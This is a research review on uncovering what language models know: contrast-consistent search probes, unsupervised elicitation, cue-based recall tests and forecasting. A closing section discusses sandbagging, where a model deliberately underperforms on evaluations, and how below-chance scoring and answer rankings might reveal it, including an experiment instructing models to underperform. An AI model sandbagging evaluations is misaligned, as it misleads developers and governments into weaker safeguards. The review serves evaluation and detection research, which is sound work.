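A probe trained on labelled answers may learn the answers from the labels rather than read them from the model. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) removes that risk by training a probe without labels. It applies to questions with two possible answers. The correct answer always ranks first or second, so every error is a near miss, whether or not the model knows the fact. Since only the order of the two answers can be informative, hidden knowledge would mean that a score computed from hidden states ranks the correct answer first more often than the output does.

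### How the method works

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a question, so a probe that measures truth should label one true and the other false. Each question gets a contrast pair: the question followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and the same question followed by "No" (x⁻). CCS runs both texts through the model and records the hidden state, φ, at the last token of each.

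The most obvious difference between the two states is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average state of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No":

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 3 after "Yes" and −3 after "No", and the second is 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false.

| Question | State with "Yes" | State with "No" | Normalised "Yes" | Normalised "No" |
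|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Olympia the capital of Washington State? | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Is Seattle the capital of Washington State? | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

The group averages are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so normalisation leaves only the number for truth. A linear probe then turns each state into a probability, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ):

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

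Training chooses the weights θ and the constant b to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would meet this condition, so the second term, confidence, favors probes that push one of the two probabilities towards zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
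|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

With θ = (0, 3) and b = 0, the probe gives the Olympia pair 0.95 and 0.05, and the Seattle pair 0.05 and 0.95. Its answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

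With θ = (0, −3), the loss is the same but every answer is reversed. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups but can't tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues report the accuracy of whichever naming of the groups scores higher on each test set. This uses only one bit of information from the labels per test set, but it means no score can fall below 50%. On 400 questions, the usual size of their test sets, coin tosses scored this way would average about 52%. Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could settle the naming without labels. Joining a true and a false statement with "and" makes a false statement, so the group it lands in should be the false one.

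### The original results

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and yes-no questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own outputs scored 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

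A simple correction for favoring one answer therefore removes more than half of contrast-consistent search's advantage over the raw output. The remaining 4 points come largely from T5, which rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. The other four models gained about 2 points on average, and RoBERTa lost 2. GPT-J, the only one of the six built like today's chat models, improved from 56.0% to 61.7%.

CCS probes transfer between tasks, which is better evidence that CCS finds something general. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that relied on a cue specific to one set of questions would not transfer this well.

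In the test closest to the idea of hidden knowledge, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting models to imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's adjusted output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have known answers that it didn't give. However, a footnote reports that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the prefix may have hurt accuracy because it was unfamiliar. The result also depended on which of the model's states CCS used. With states from the part of UnifiedQA that produces the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

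### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by:

p(x⁺) = h(q)

p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" proves that a probe can reach zero loss in contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the question has the property, the probe assigns probability 1 to the version answered "yes" and 0 to the version answered "no"; otherwise it swaps them. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The paper also proves, using a slightly corrected loss, that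 for any probe there is another with the same loss that classifies the questions in any way one chooses.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. The features that a probe might plausibly find instead of truth are therefore others that the model represents clearly. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that "true and commonly believed" is one candidate. The probabilities that a statement has and lacks this property add up to 1, just as they do for truth.

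A test set may not be able to distinguish a direction that tracks truth from one that tracks popular belief. Suppose that 95% of its statements are either true and widely believed or false and widely rejected. A direction that tracks popular belief would score 95%, missing only the statements that most people get wrong. A direction that tracks truth with 10% noise would score lower.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on simple facts and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", using LLaMA 30B. The loss fell as low as 0.003, but accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. At one layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had learned to detect the word "not".

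Normalisation should have prevented this, and would have with a linear probe. Subtracting the averages gives both groups the same mean score before the sigmoid, so a linear probe can't put nearly all of one group near 1 and nearly all of the other near 0. The reported figures come from a small neural network with 100 hidden units, which can separate the groups this way. The probe therefore detected "not" partly because it was nonlinear, although the researchers found near-chance accuracy with every version they tried. Negation seems manageable with labels. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

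### Distractors and characters

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features CCS finds in practice. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50% for CCS and the other unsupervised methods. Many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

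This needs explaining, because both texts in a pair end with the same added word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that models also represent combinations of features. For instance, the hidden state in the earlier example could have a third number, which is 2 for "Yes" with "Banana" or "No" with "Shed", and −2 for the other two combinations. This number changes sign within each pair, as truth does. It averages zero over all the "Yes" texts, so normalisation doesn't remove it. A weight of 3 on this number gives a loss of about 0.000006, compared with 0.002 for the same weight on truth, only because this number is larger.

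They also show why size matters so much. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two normalised states along some direction. The variance of their difference is:

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The difference between a pair's two states is large when both lie far from zero (confidence) and on opposite sides of it (consistency). Contrast-consistent search (CCS) therefore tends to find the direction in which the pairs differ most. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds that direction without testing for logical consistency, scored 70.1% in the original study, almost as high as CCS.

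A more realistic distractor was the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. When the prompt ended with Alice's view of the review and then "I think it is", the probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a warning that unsupervised methods may find a simulated person's beliefs. They also note a more mundane possibility, that the probe detects whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches the one before it.

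They tried to rule out word matching by describing a character, Alice, who always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies, while PCA remained accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this on three other models, but work with labelled data supports the wider concern. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed.

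### Normalising in clusters

To fix this, Laurito and colleagues normalise similar questions together. They average the two states in each pair, which cancels anything that flips between them, and use an algorithm to group the averages. They then subtract the mean within each group. In the example, every "Yes" text in the "Banana" group has a third number of 2, so subtracting the group's mean removes it and leaves truth. The table gives accuracy on the reviews for Mistral-7B.

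| Probe | Random words, ordinary | Random words, clustered | Alice's view, ordinary | Alice's view, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Trained with labels | 94% | – | 85% | – |

The gains are large where a distractor had ruined the probe, but the probe still does worse than one trained with labels. The method also assumes that the average of a pair doesn't reveal the answer. A film review appears in both texts of its pair, so its sentiment could survive the averaging. If the algorithm grouped positive reviews together, subtracting the group's mean would erase the feature the probe is meant to find. Laurito and colleagues say this doesn't seem to happen in practice but needs more study.

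Clustering did not reduce the influence of prompt wording, another problem that Farquhar and colleagues had raised. On a set of claims that includes common misconceptions, adding a careful "Professor Smith" to the prompt raised CCS's accuracy from 66% to 76%, with or without clustering. A labelled probe scored 81% with both prompts, so the information was equally available and the wording changed only how easily an unsupervised method could find it.

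### Searching for labels that fit together

Newer methods look for more than opposite answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a whole set of labels that the model finds predictable from one another. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is:

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

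The constant α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. Labelling everything "true" would make each label easy to predict, so the second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum "true". The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the labels.

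| Task | CCS | ICM | Human-provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The comparison favors ICM because it retrains the model, whereas CCS only fits a probe. Still, ICM seemed to do nearly as well as training on correct labels, without using any. It was also 80% accurate at guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, compared with 60% for people. But ICM did no better than chance when the researchers secretly defined good poems as those containing the word "sun". It can find only a concept that the task already makes prominent in the model.

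Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels don't reveal the correct answers, so most of that gap came from the model not having grasped the task. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which lowered the unaided scores.

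The TruthfulQA result has a more serious flaw, because its check for contradictions used the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. Its answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which are all wrong, so the check forced them to share a label. A model that could reject Rome would get the other three right without having to judge them. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, ICM's label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

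### Harder tests

Most of these tests have equal numbers of true and false items and no feature more prominent than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed those advantages. They tested CCS, PCA, the feedback method and several combinations, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, and none was reliable.

When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen maths solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points when punctuation was added and less than 2 when the tense was changed, which fits the view that more prominent distractors do more damage. On political statements, the researchers asked for factual accuracy, but all the methods except combinations of PCA probes matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

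Unequal numbers of true and false items had mixed effects. If every training solution is correct, every "Yes" text is true, so normalisation removes information about truth along with information about the last word. CCS did worse in that case, but it did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong, which the same argument doesn't explain. No unsupervised method exceeded an AUC of 0.75 at detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training commands were safe. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, an unrelated and much easier task, reached 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B one.

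The methods were also confident on questions with no factual answer. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgments, their scores varied about as much for the judgments as for the maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account, also reports that the feedback method ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

### From a consistent direction to a belief

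A low CCS loss supports only the claim that the hidden states contain some feature that flips between the two answers. If this feature matches the truth on labelled questions more often than the output score does, a researcher can also claim that the hidden states rank those answer pairs more accurately than that score. This second claim is about what information the hidden states contain, and it extends to unlabelled questions only if the feature keeps matching the truth there.

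The probe's numbers don't measure how close the model came to the other answer. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is. So 0.99 for "Olympia" doesn't mean the model is 99% sure.

The feature represents what the model believes only if the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts contain information from the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own predictions. The CCS loss doesn't measure whether the model uses a feature, so checking this takes a causal test, as it does for lens readings.

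A model's beliefs can also be false. If a model believes Seattle is the capital, a perfect reading of that belief would be scored as wrong. The most accurate direction may therefore not be the one closest to the model's beliefs, so researchers need to test for beliefs on models whose beliefs they already know. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in their written reasoning. The study didn't include CCS, but every detector that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie.

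## Do near misses predict which answers can be recovered?

If a model knows an answer that it ranks just below the one it gives, a small intervention should get it to give that answer instead. Trying to recover such answers therefore tests whether a near-miss ranking indicates knowledge. But an intervention that reveals something about the answer can also help a model guess it.

### Supplying the first token

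In first-token cueing, Sok and colleagues wrote the first token of the gold answer at the start of a model's reply and let the model continue. For example, a model that had answered "Seattle" instead of "Olympia" might be given "Oly" and have to supply the rest.

The experiments tested 16 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three English question sets. The models used greedy decoding, and another language model graded the answers. The main results leave out one-token answers, because the cue for those is the whole answer.

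The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of errors, depending on the model. It corrected at least 40% in all but the three weakest models, and size made little further difference. Llama-3.1 70B made a third fewer errors than the 8B version, but the cue corrected about 46% of each model's errors.

The cue's effect depended on which token it used. A random first token lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points, and a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models. Even the right token turned 4% to 37% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, and the smallest model was affected most.

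### Rank and recovery

The table groups the errors by the rank of the gold answer's first token before the cue. The last column is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

| Rank of the gold token | Share of all errors | Fixed by the cue | Share of all fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% | 1% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% | 32% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% | 34% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% | 23% |
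| Above 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% | 9% |

In the first row, the model had already started with the right token and gone wrong later, so the cue changed nothing. The few fixes there probably come from small differences between runs.

Rank predicts recovery. The gold token ranked 2 to 5 about 2.4 times as often among the errors that the cue fixed as among those it didn't. If the same likelihood ratio held between errors where the model knows the answer and errors where it doesn't, a near miss would raise the probability that the model knows the answer from the 30% used in earlier examples to about 51%.

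However, a model may know an answer even when it ranks the gold token low. The cue fixed 30% of the errors in which more than 1,000 tokens ranked above the gold one. About two-thirds of the errors it fixed had a gold token outside the top five, so a search limited to near misses would overlook most of the answers that this cue can recover.

### How much does the cue give away?

A cue can also help a model that doesn't know the fact. Sok and colleagues note that anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. In the Washington example, a model that knew only that Seattle, Olympia, Tacoma and Spokane are cities in the state could pick Olympia from the letter "O" alone. Guessing could therefore produce both the near miss and the recovery.

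Some results suggest that information in the cue contributes to the gain. Longer first tokens helped more, and gains were small in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. But tokens that identified one answer in the dataset didn't help most. The researchers compared the cue with a perfect choice among the answers a model reached from its own likely first tokens. When those tokens didn't include the gold token, the cue beat the perfect choice by about 8 points if only one answer in the dataset began with the gold token, and by 10 to 16 points if 2 to 20 answers did. This is evidence against the cue helping simply by giving away the answer, although a token that begins many answers in a dataset may still fit only one plausible answer to a particular question.

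Xia and colleagues used a smaller cue in their test of naming words from definitions. After a model had failed to name a word 21 times, they gave it the word's first letter in English, or first character in Chinese, and drew 20 more samples. As a control, they drew another 20 without the cue.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Another 20 samples, no cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
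| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B, which had answered "isolationism" 21 times, produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples when told that the word began with "u". Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may be searching its vocabulary for a word that fits both the letter and the definition. To test this, they also cued decoys, which were real words that were not the answer. On the same English items, models produced the decoys 14% to 21% of the time and the targets 53% to 73% of the time. Among targets and decoys that fitted the definition equally well, targets still had a 29-point advantage in English. That estimate comes from only 44 items, and there was no clear advantage in Chinese.

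The method also worked poorly on 300 facts that were not about words, where the cue recovered only 2.0%. Sok and colleagues reported much higher rates for facts, perhaps partly because their test was easier, since they took the model's errors from a single greedy answer and their cues averaged three to four characters.

### Comparing matched starts

Sok and colleagues designed a crossed-cue control to separate recognition from information in the cue. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a person, location or date, and gave each question the correct starts of both answers. For example, questions about the capitals of Washington and Kenya might each get "Oly" and "Nair". Every token serves once as a correct start and once as an incorrect one, which cancels effects of the token itself, such as a model always continuing "Leon" with "ardo".

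The test used only questions for which the correct start was not among the model's likely candidates. The main comparison also required the model to have given the two starts probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. If a cue only narrows the options, the model should be about equally confident after either start. The researchers measured confidence by the average entropy of the continuation, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence.

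Both starts changed the model's answer on most questions, at similar rates, so a changed answer is not a sign of knowledge. But the four models continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. Answer type and prior probability therefore don't explain the whole effect of the cue.

The preference is modest. If a model always preferred the correct start when it knew the fact and chose at random otherwise, rates of 60% and 67% would mean that it knew about a fifth and a third of the facts, respectively.

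Clues in the question could also explain some of this preference. "Nair" doesn't begin the name of any well-known city in Washington, so a model that had learned only which cities are in the state would still continue "Oly" more confidently. Matching on finer types, such as city or country, lowered the preference only slightly in Llama-3.1 8B, from 72% to 69% of pairs. A stricter control would compare "Oly" with the start of another Washington city's name.

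In one experiment, Llama-3.1 8B completed an answer from its most probable token for each of the 26 letters and ten digits. At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64% of questions, but choosing the answer with the highest total probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%.

When the model's first character was wrong, it continued more confidently from the correct character than from the typical alternative in 83% of questions, but more confidently than from its own wrong character in only 40%. Confidence can therefore help produce a shortlist, but choosing by confidence without the gold answer would usually still favor the original error.

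### Encoding and recall

Calderon and colleagues gave models a much larger cue: the text that leads up to a fact in Wikipedia. Their test covers 2,150 facts and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered every question eight times, and the researchers calculated a grade, leaving out responses that were only partly correct or impossible to judge:

g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

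Two questions test whether a model has encoded, or stored, the fact. One asks it to continue the passage from just before the answer, and the other replaces the last sentence with a direct question. Four more test knowledge without the passage, with two phrasings in each direction. The definitions are:

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four knowledge questions

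The researchers asked the knowledge questions both with and without "thinking", their term for a chain of thought, but always tested encoding without it. They used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
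| Recall failure | Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. The paper's introduction gives this range as 25% to 33%.

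The definitions create part of this gap, because a model needs to pass only one encoding question to count as encoding a fact, but all four knowledge questions to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which ask for the same answer as the encoding questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, so a substantial gap remains.

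These results also imply that a near miss adds less information when a model has encoded most of the facts it gets wrong. Of the facts that GPT-5 didn't know without thinking, about 88% were encoded. When such a model gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, it has probably stored that fact, whether or not the gold answer ranked highly. The figure for Gemma 3 27B is 63%, so a ranking can add more.

### Does the passage give the answer away?

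A passage contains far more clues than a single token. In one example, the answer is the bassist who helped form the band Love and Money. The passage says the band formed in Glasgow in 1985 and names three other members. These details suggest a Scottish man's name, but they wouldn't let most readers guess "Bobby Paterson".

Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select answers it judged hard to guess, and no passage contains its answer. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't make most answers obvious. But larger models are better guessers and could guess more of the answers from the passages.

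The correction used for shuffled answers can also estimate how much of the recall gap comes from guessing with leaked clues. If GPT-5 could guess 40% of the answers it hadn't stored, it would still need to have stored 92% of the facts to score 95.3%. Guessing would explain the whole gap only if GPT-5 could guess about 88% of the answers it hadn't stored. Leaked clues therefore probably inflate the encoding scores somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gap in the strongest models.

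The results for obscure facts need more caution. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. However, if the encoding test gave answers away, it would also show little difference between rare and popular facts, just as Hits@100 barely changed with popularity. Running the test on passages about events after a model's training data ended would check this directly.

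### What reasoning recovers

Thinking avoids leaked clues because the model receives no new information. In models trained to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5% to 20% of facts that were not encoded. This difference is good evidence that the encoding test measures something real.

Calderon and colleagues found that when the models trained to think did so, their correct answers became more consistent across the eight responses. More varied answers would give each model more chances to be right by luck, but would not explain this increase in consistency. In most of the Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, at least one of the eight responses was right more often, but consistency fell.

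Inference is harder to rule out. A model that doesn't remember where Oasis played their first gig might work it out from knowing that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there. Models probably know more about the subjects of facts they have encoded, so inference, like retrieval, would recover more of those facts. The researchers consider retrieval the simpler explanation because the questions don't require several steps.

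Reasoning and first-token cueing also tend to fix the same errors. Sok and colleagues drew 16 samples with reasoning for each question and counted an error as recovered if any sample was right. For Llama-3.1 8B, the cue fixed 60% of the errors that reasoning recovered and 27% of the rest. This makes it more likely that many of the errors the cue fixed were recall failures, although both methods would also fix errors on questions whose answers are easy to guess. Xia and colleagues found that reasoning without a cue also helped models name words. Compared with the same number of ordinary retries, the gain was 31 points in English but only 6 in Chinese.

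### Forecasting what a larger model will answer

Larger models rank the correct next token higher on average. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) reports that the share of correct next tokens ranked in the top k rises smoothly with model size, following a power law. A near miss might also suggest that a larger or better-trained model will get the question right, but this trend covers many tokens in ordinary text and can't identify which questions a larger model will answer correctly.

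Individual questions are harder to forecast because the probabilities of the wrong answers change too. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question where the correct option has a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three options share the remaining 0.6 equally, but incorrectly if one of them gets nearly all of it.

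They studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice tests, using versions trained with different amounts of computing power. For each question, they measured how closely the model's score followed the amount of computing power. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. They then divided that option's probability by the total for all the options:

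relative probability = p(correct option) / Σ p(all options)

With this score, only 40% of questions had such a strong correlation. Accuracy followed computing power even less closely.

More training often raised the probabilities of right and wrong options together. In an invented example, Olympia's probability rises from 2% to 20% to 70% as a model improves, while Seattle's goes from 1% to 45% to 15%. The model is right, then wrong, then right again, even though the probability of the correct answer rises throughout. We can't tell from Olympia's second place in the middle version which way Seattle's probability will move. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting each wrong option separately, but leave open whether this would work.

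A newer paper, *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), had more success with averages over many questions. The probability of the correct answer predicted accuracy with an r² above 0.4 for 16 of 17 world regions on survey questions about values, but for only 15 of 24 psychology experiments. An r² above 0.4 can still leave up to 60% of the variation unexplained. The researchers had also adjusted the tasks and prompts to make probability and accuracy agree, so the relationship may be weaker on other tests.

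To test whether near misses predict which errors a model's next version will correct, researchers would need to follow the same questions across versions. If ranking second is informative, the next version should correct a larger share of the errors in which the right answer ranked second than of those in which it ranked third or fourth. The comparison should also control for how far ahead the wrong answer was, since a narrow lead is easier to reverse whether or not the model has stored the fact.

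## When does the ranking of answers point to sandbagging?

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Developers and governments use evaluations to judge how dangerous a model is, so a model that hid an ability could be released with weaker safeguards than it needs. A model needs some information about which answer is right to avoid it on purpose, and its ranking of the alternatives might reveal that information. If a model names Seattle as Washington's capital and ranks "Olympia" second, it may be hiding what it knows, or it may have stored the fact and unintentionally failed to recall it.

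### What each explanation predicts

The table shows where the gold answer should rank in a ten-option question under different explanations for a low score.

| Explanation | Expected rank of the gold answer |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the answer | The base rate, which is 10% for each place if all the options look equally plausible |
| It knows the answer but fails to recall it | Often just below the answer it gives |
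| It avoids the answer by switching to the next best option | Second |
| It avoids the answer by choosing the option that looks worst | Last, or close to it |
| It always picks the same letter | Wherever its preference for letters happens to put it |
| It imitates a weaker model | Wherever the weaker model would rank it |

A recall failure or a switch to the next best option would explain a near miss well, and imitation of a weaker model could also produce one. Suppose that 1% of a model's errors are deliberate, and that the gold answer ranks second in all of those and in 20% of the other errors. The likelihood ratio is 5, so finding the gold answer in second place raises the probability that an error is deliberate from 1% to about 5%.

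A gold answer in last place is a more distinctive sign of sandbagging, because neither ignorance nor a recall failure would put it there especially often. A single case means little, since a model that was guessing would rank the gold answer last in 10% of questions. If it ranked last in half of 500 questions, that would need another explanation. But a model that is avoiding an answer may not rank it last. When a model obeyed Rana's instruction not to use an obvious word, that word still had an average probability of 0.22 at the output.

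### Scoring below chance

Psychologists face a similar problem with people who pretend to have lost their memory or hearing. In symptom validity testing, they ask multiple-choice questions that someone with the claimed problem could only guess at. A person who scores far below chance must know something about the answers and be using it to get them wrong.

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. In more than ten trials, Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time. Someone who was guessing would have a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of being wrong ten times in a row.

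In general, if a guesser has a probability p of being right on each of n questions, the chance of getting at most c right is:

P(at most c correct) = Σₖ₌₀ᶜ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With ten options, a guesser's chance of answering a question correctly, p, is 0.1. A guesser would get none of 20 questions right 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so even a score of zero doesn't prove that a model is avoiding correct answers. With 100 questions, a guesser would average ten correct answers, and would get five or fewer 5.8% of the time and four or fewer 2.4% of the time. A score must therefore be four or lower to meet the usual 5% limit.

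| Options | Chance that a guesser gets none of 20 right | Highest score out of 100 that counts as below chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001% | 41 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 17 |
| 10 | 12% | 4 |

*Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) gives limits like these for hearing tests, but on long tests they classify scores as below chance too readily. The limits are based on the probability of getting exactly a given score, but they should be based on the probability of getting that score or lower. For example, they classify 45 correct answers out of 100 two-option questions as below chance. A guesser gets exactly 45 right 4.8% of the time, but gets 45 or fewer right 18% of the time.

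Extra options also weaken the link between a low score and knowledge. With two options, a model needs the same information to avoid the right answer as to choose it, but with more, it can avoid the right answer by picking something absurd. If the options for the capital of Washington State include Nairobi, a model that knows only that Nairobi is in Kenya can pick it and be sure of being wrong.

The test also misses many people who are faking. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier laboratory studies in which the test detected 40% to 60% of them and correctly cleared about 95% of genuine cases. Around 40% of people told to fake a problem chose wrong answers. Another 45% to 50% guessed how the test worked and mixed right and wrong answers to score near chance.

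### Telling models to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the clinical test on three small models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini), with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials across the three models. The sandbagging instruction was to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model.

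After a correction for running 12 tests, one for each combination of model and subject, a score had to be 29 or lower out of 500 (5.8%) to count as below chance. None of the 12 scores was close to that threshold, and the lowest was Llama's 15.6% in law.

Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction to do badly. Depending on the subject, they gave the same answer as in the honest condition on 61% to 89% of questions. Llama's accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points, mainly because it favored certain letters. It answered E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%, although it had used all ten letters about equally when answering honestly. On physics questions whose right answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 points.

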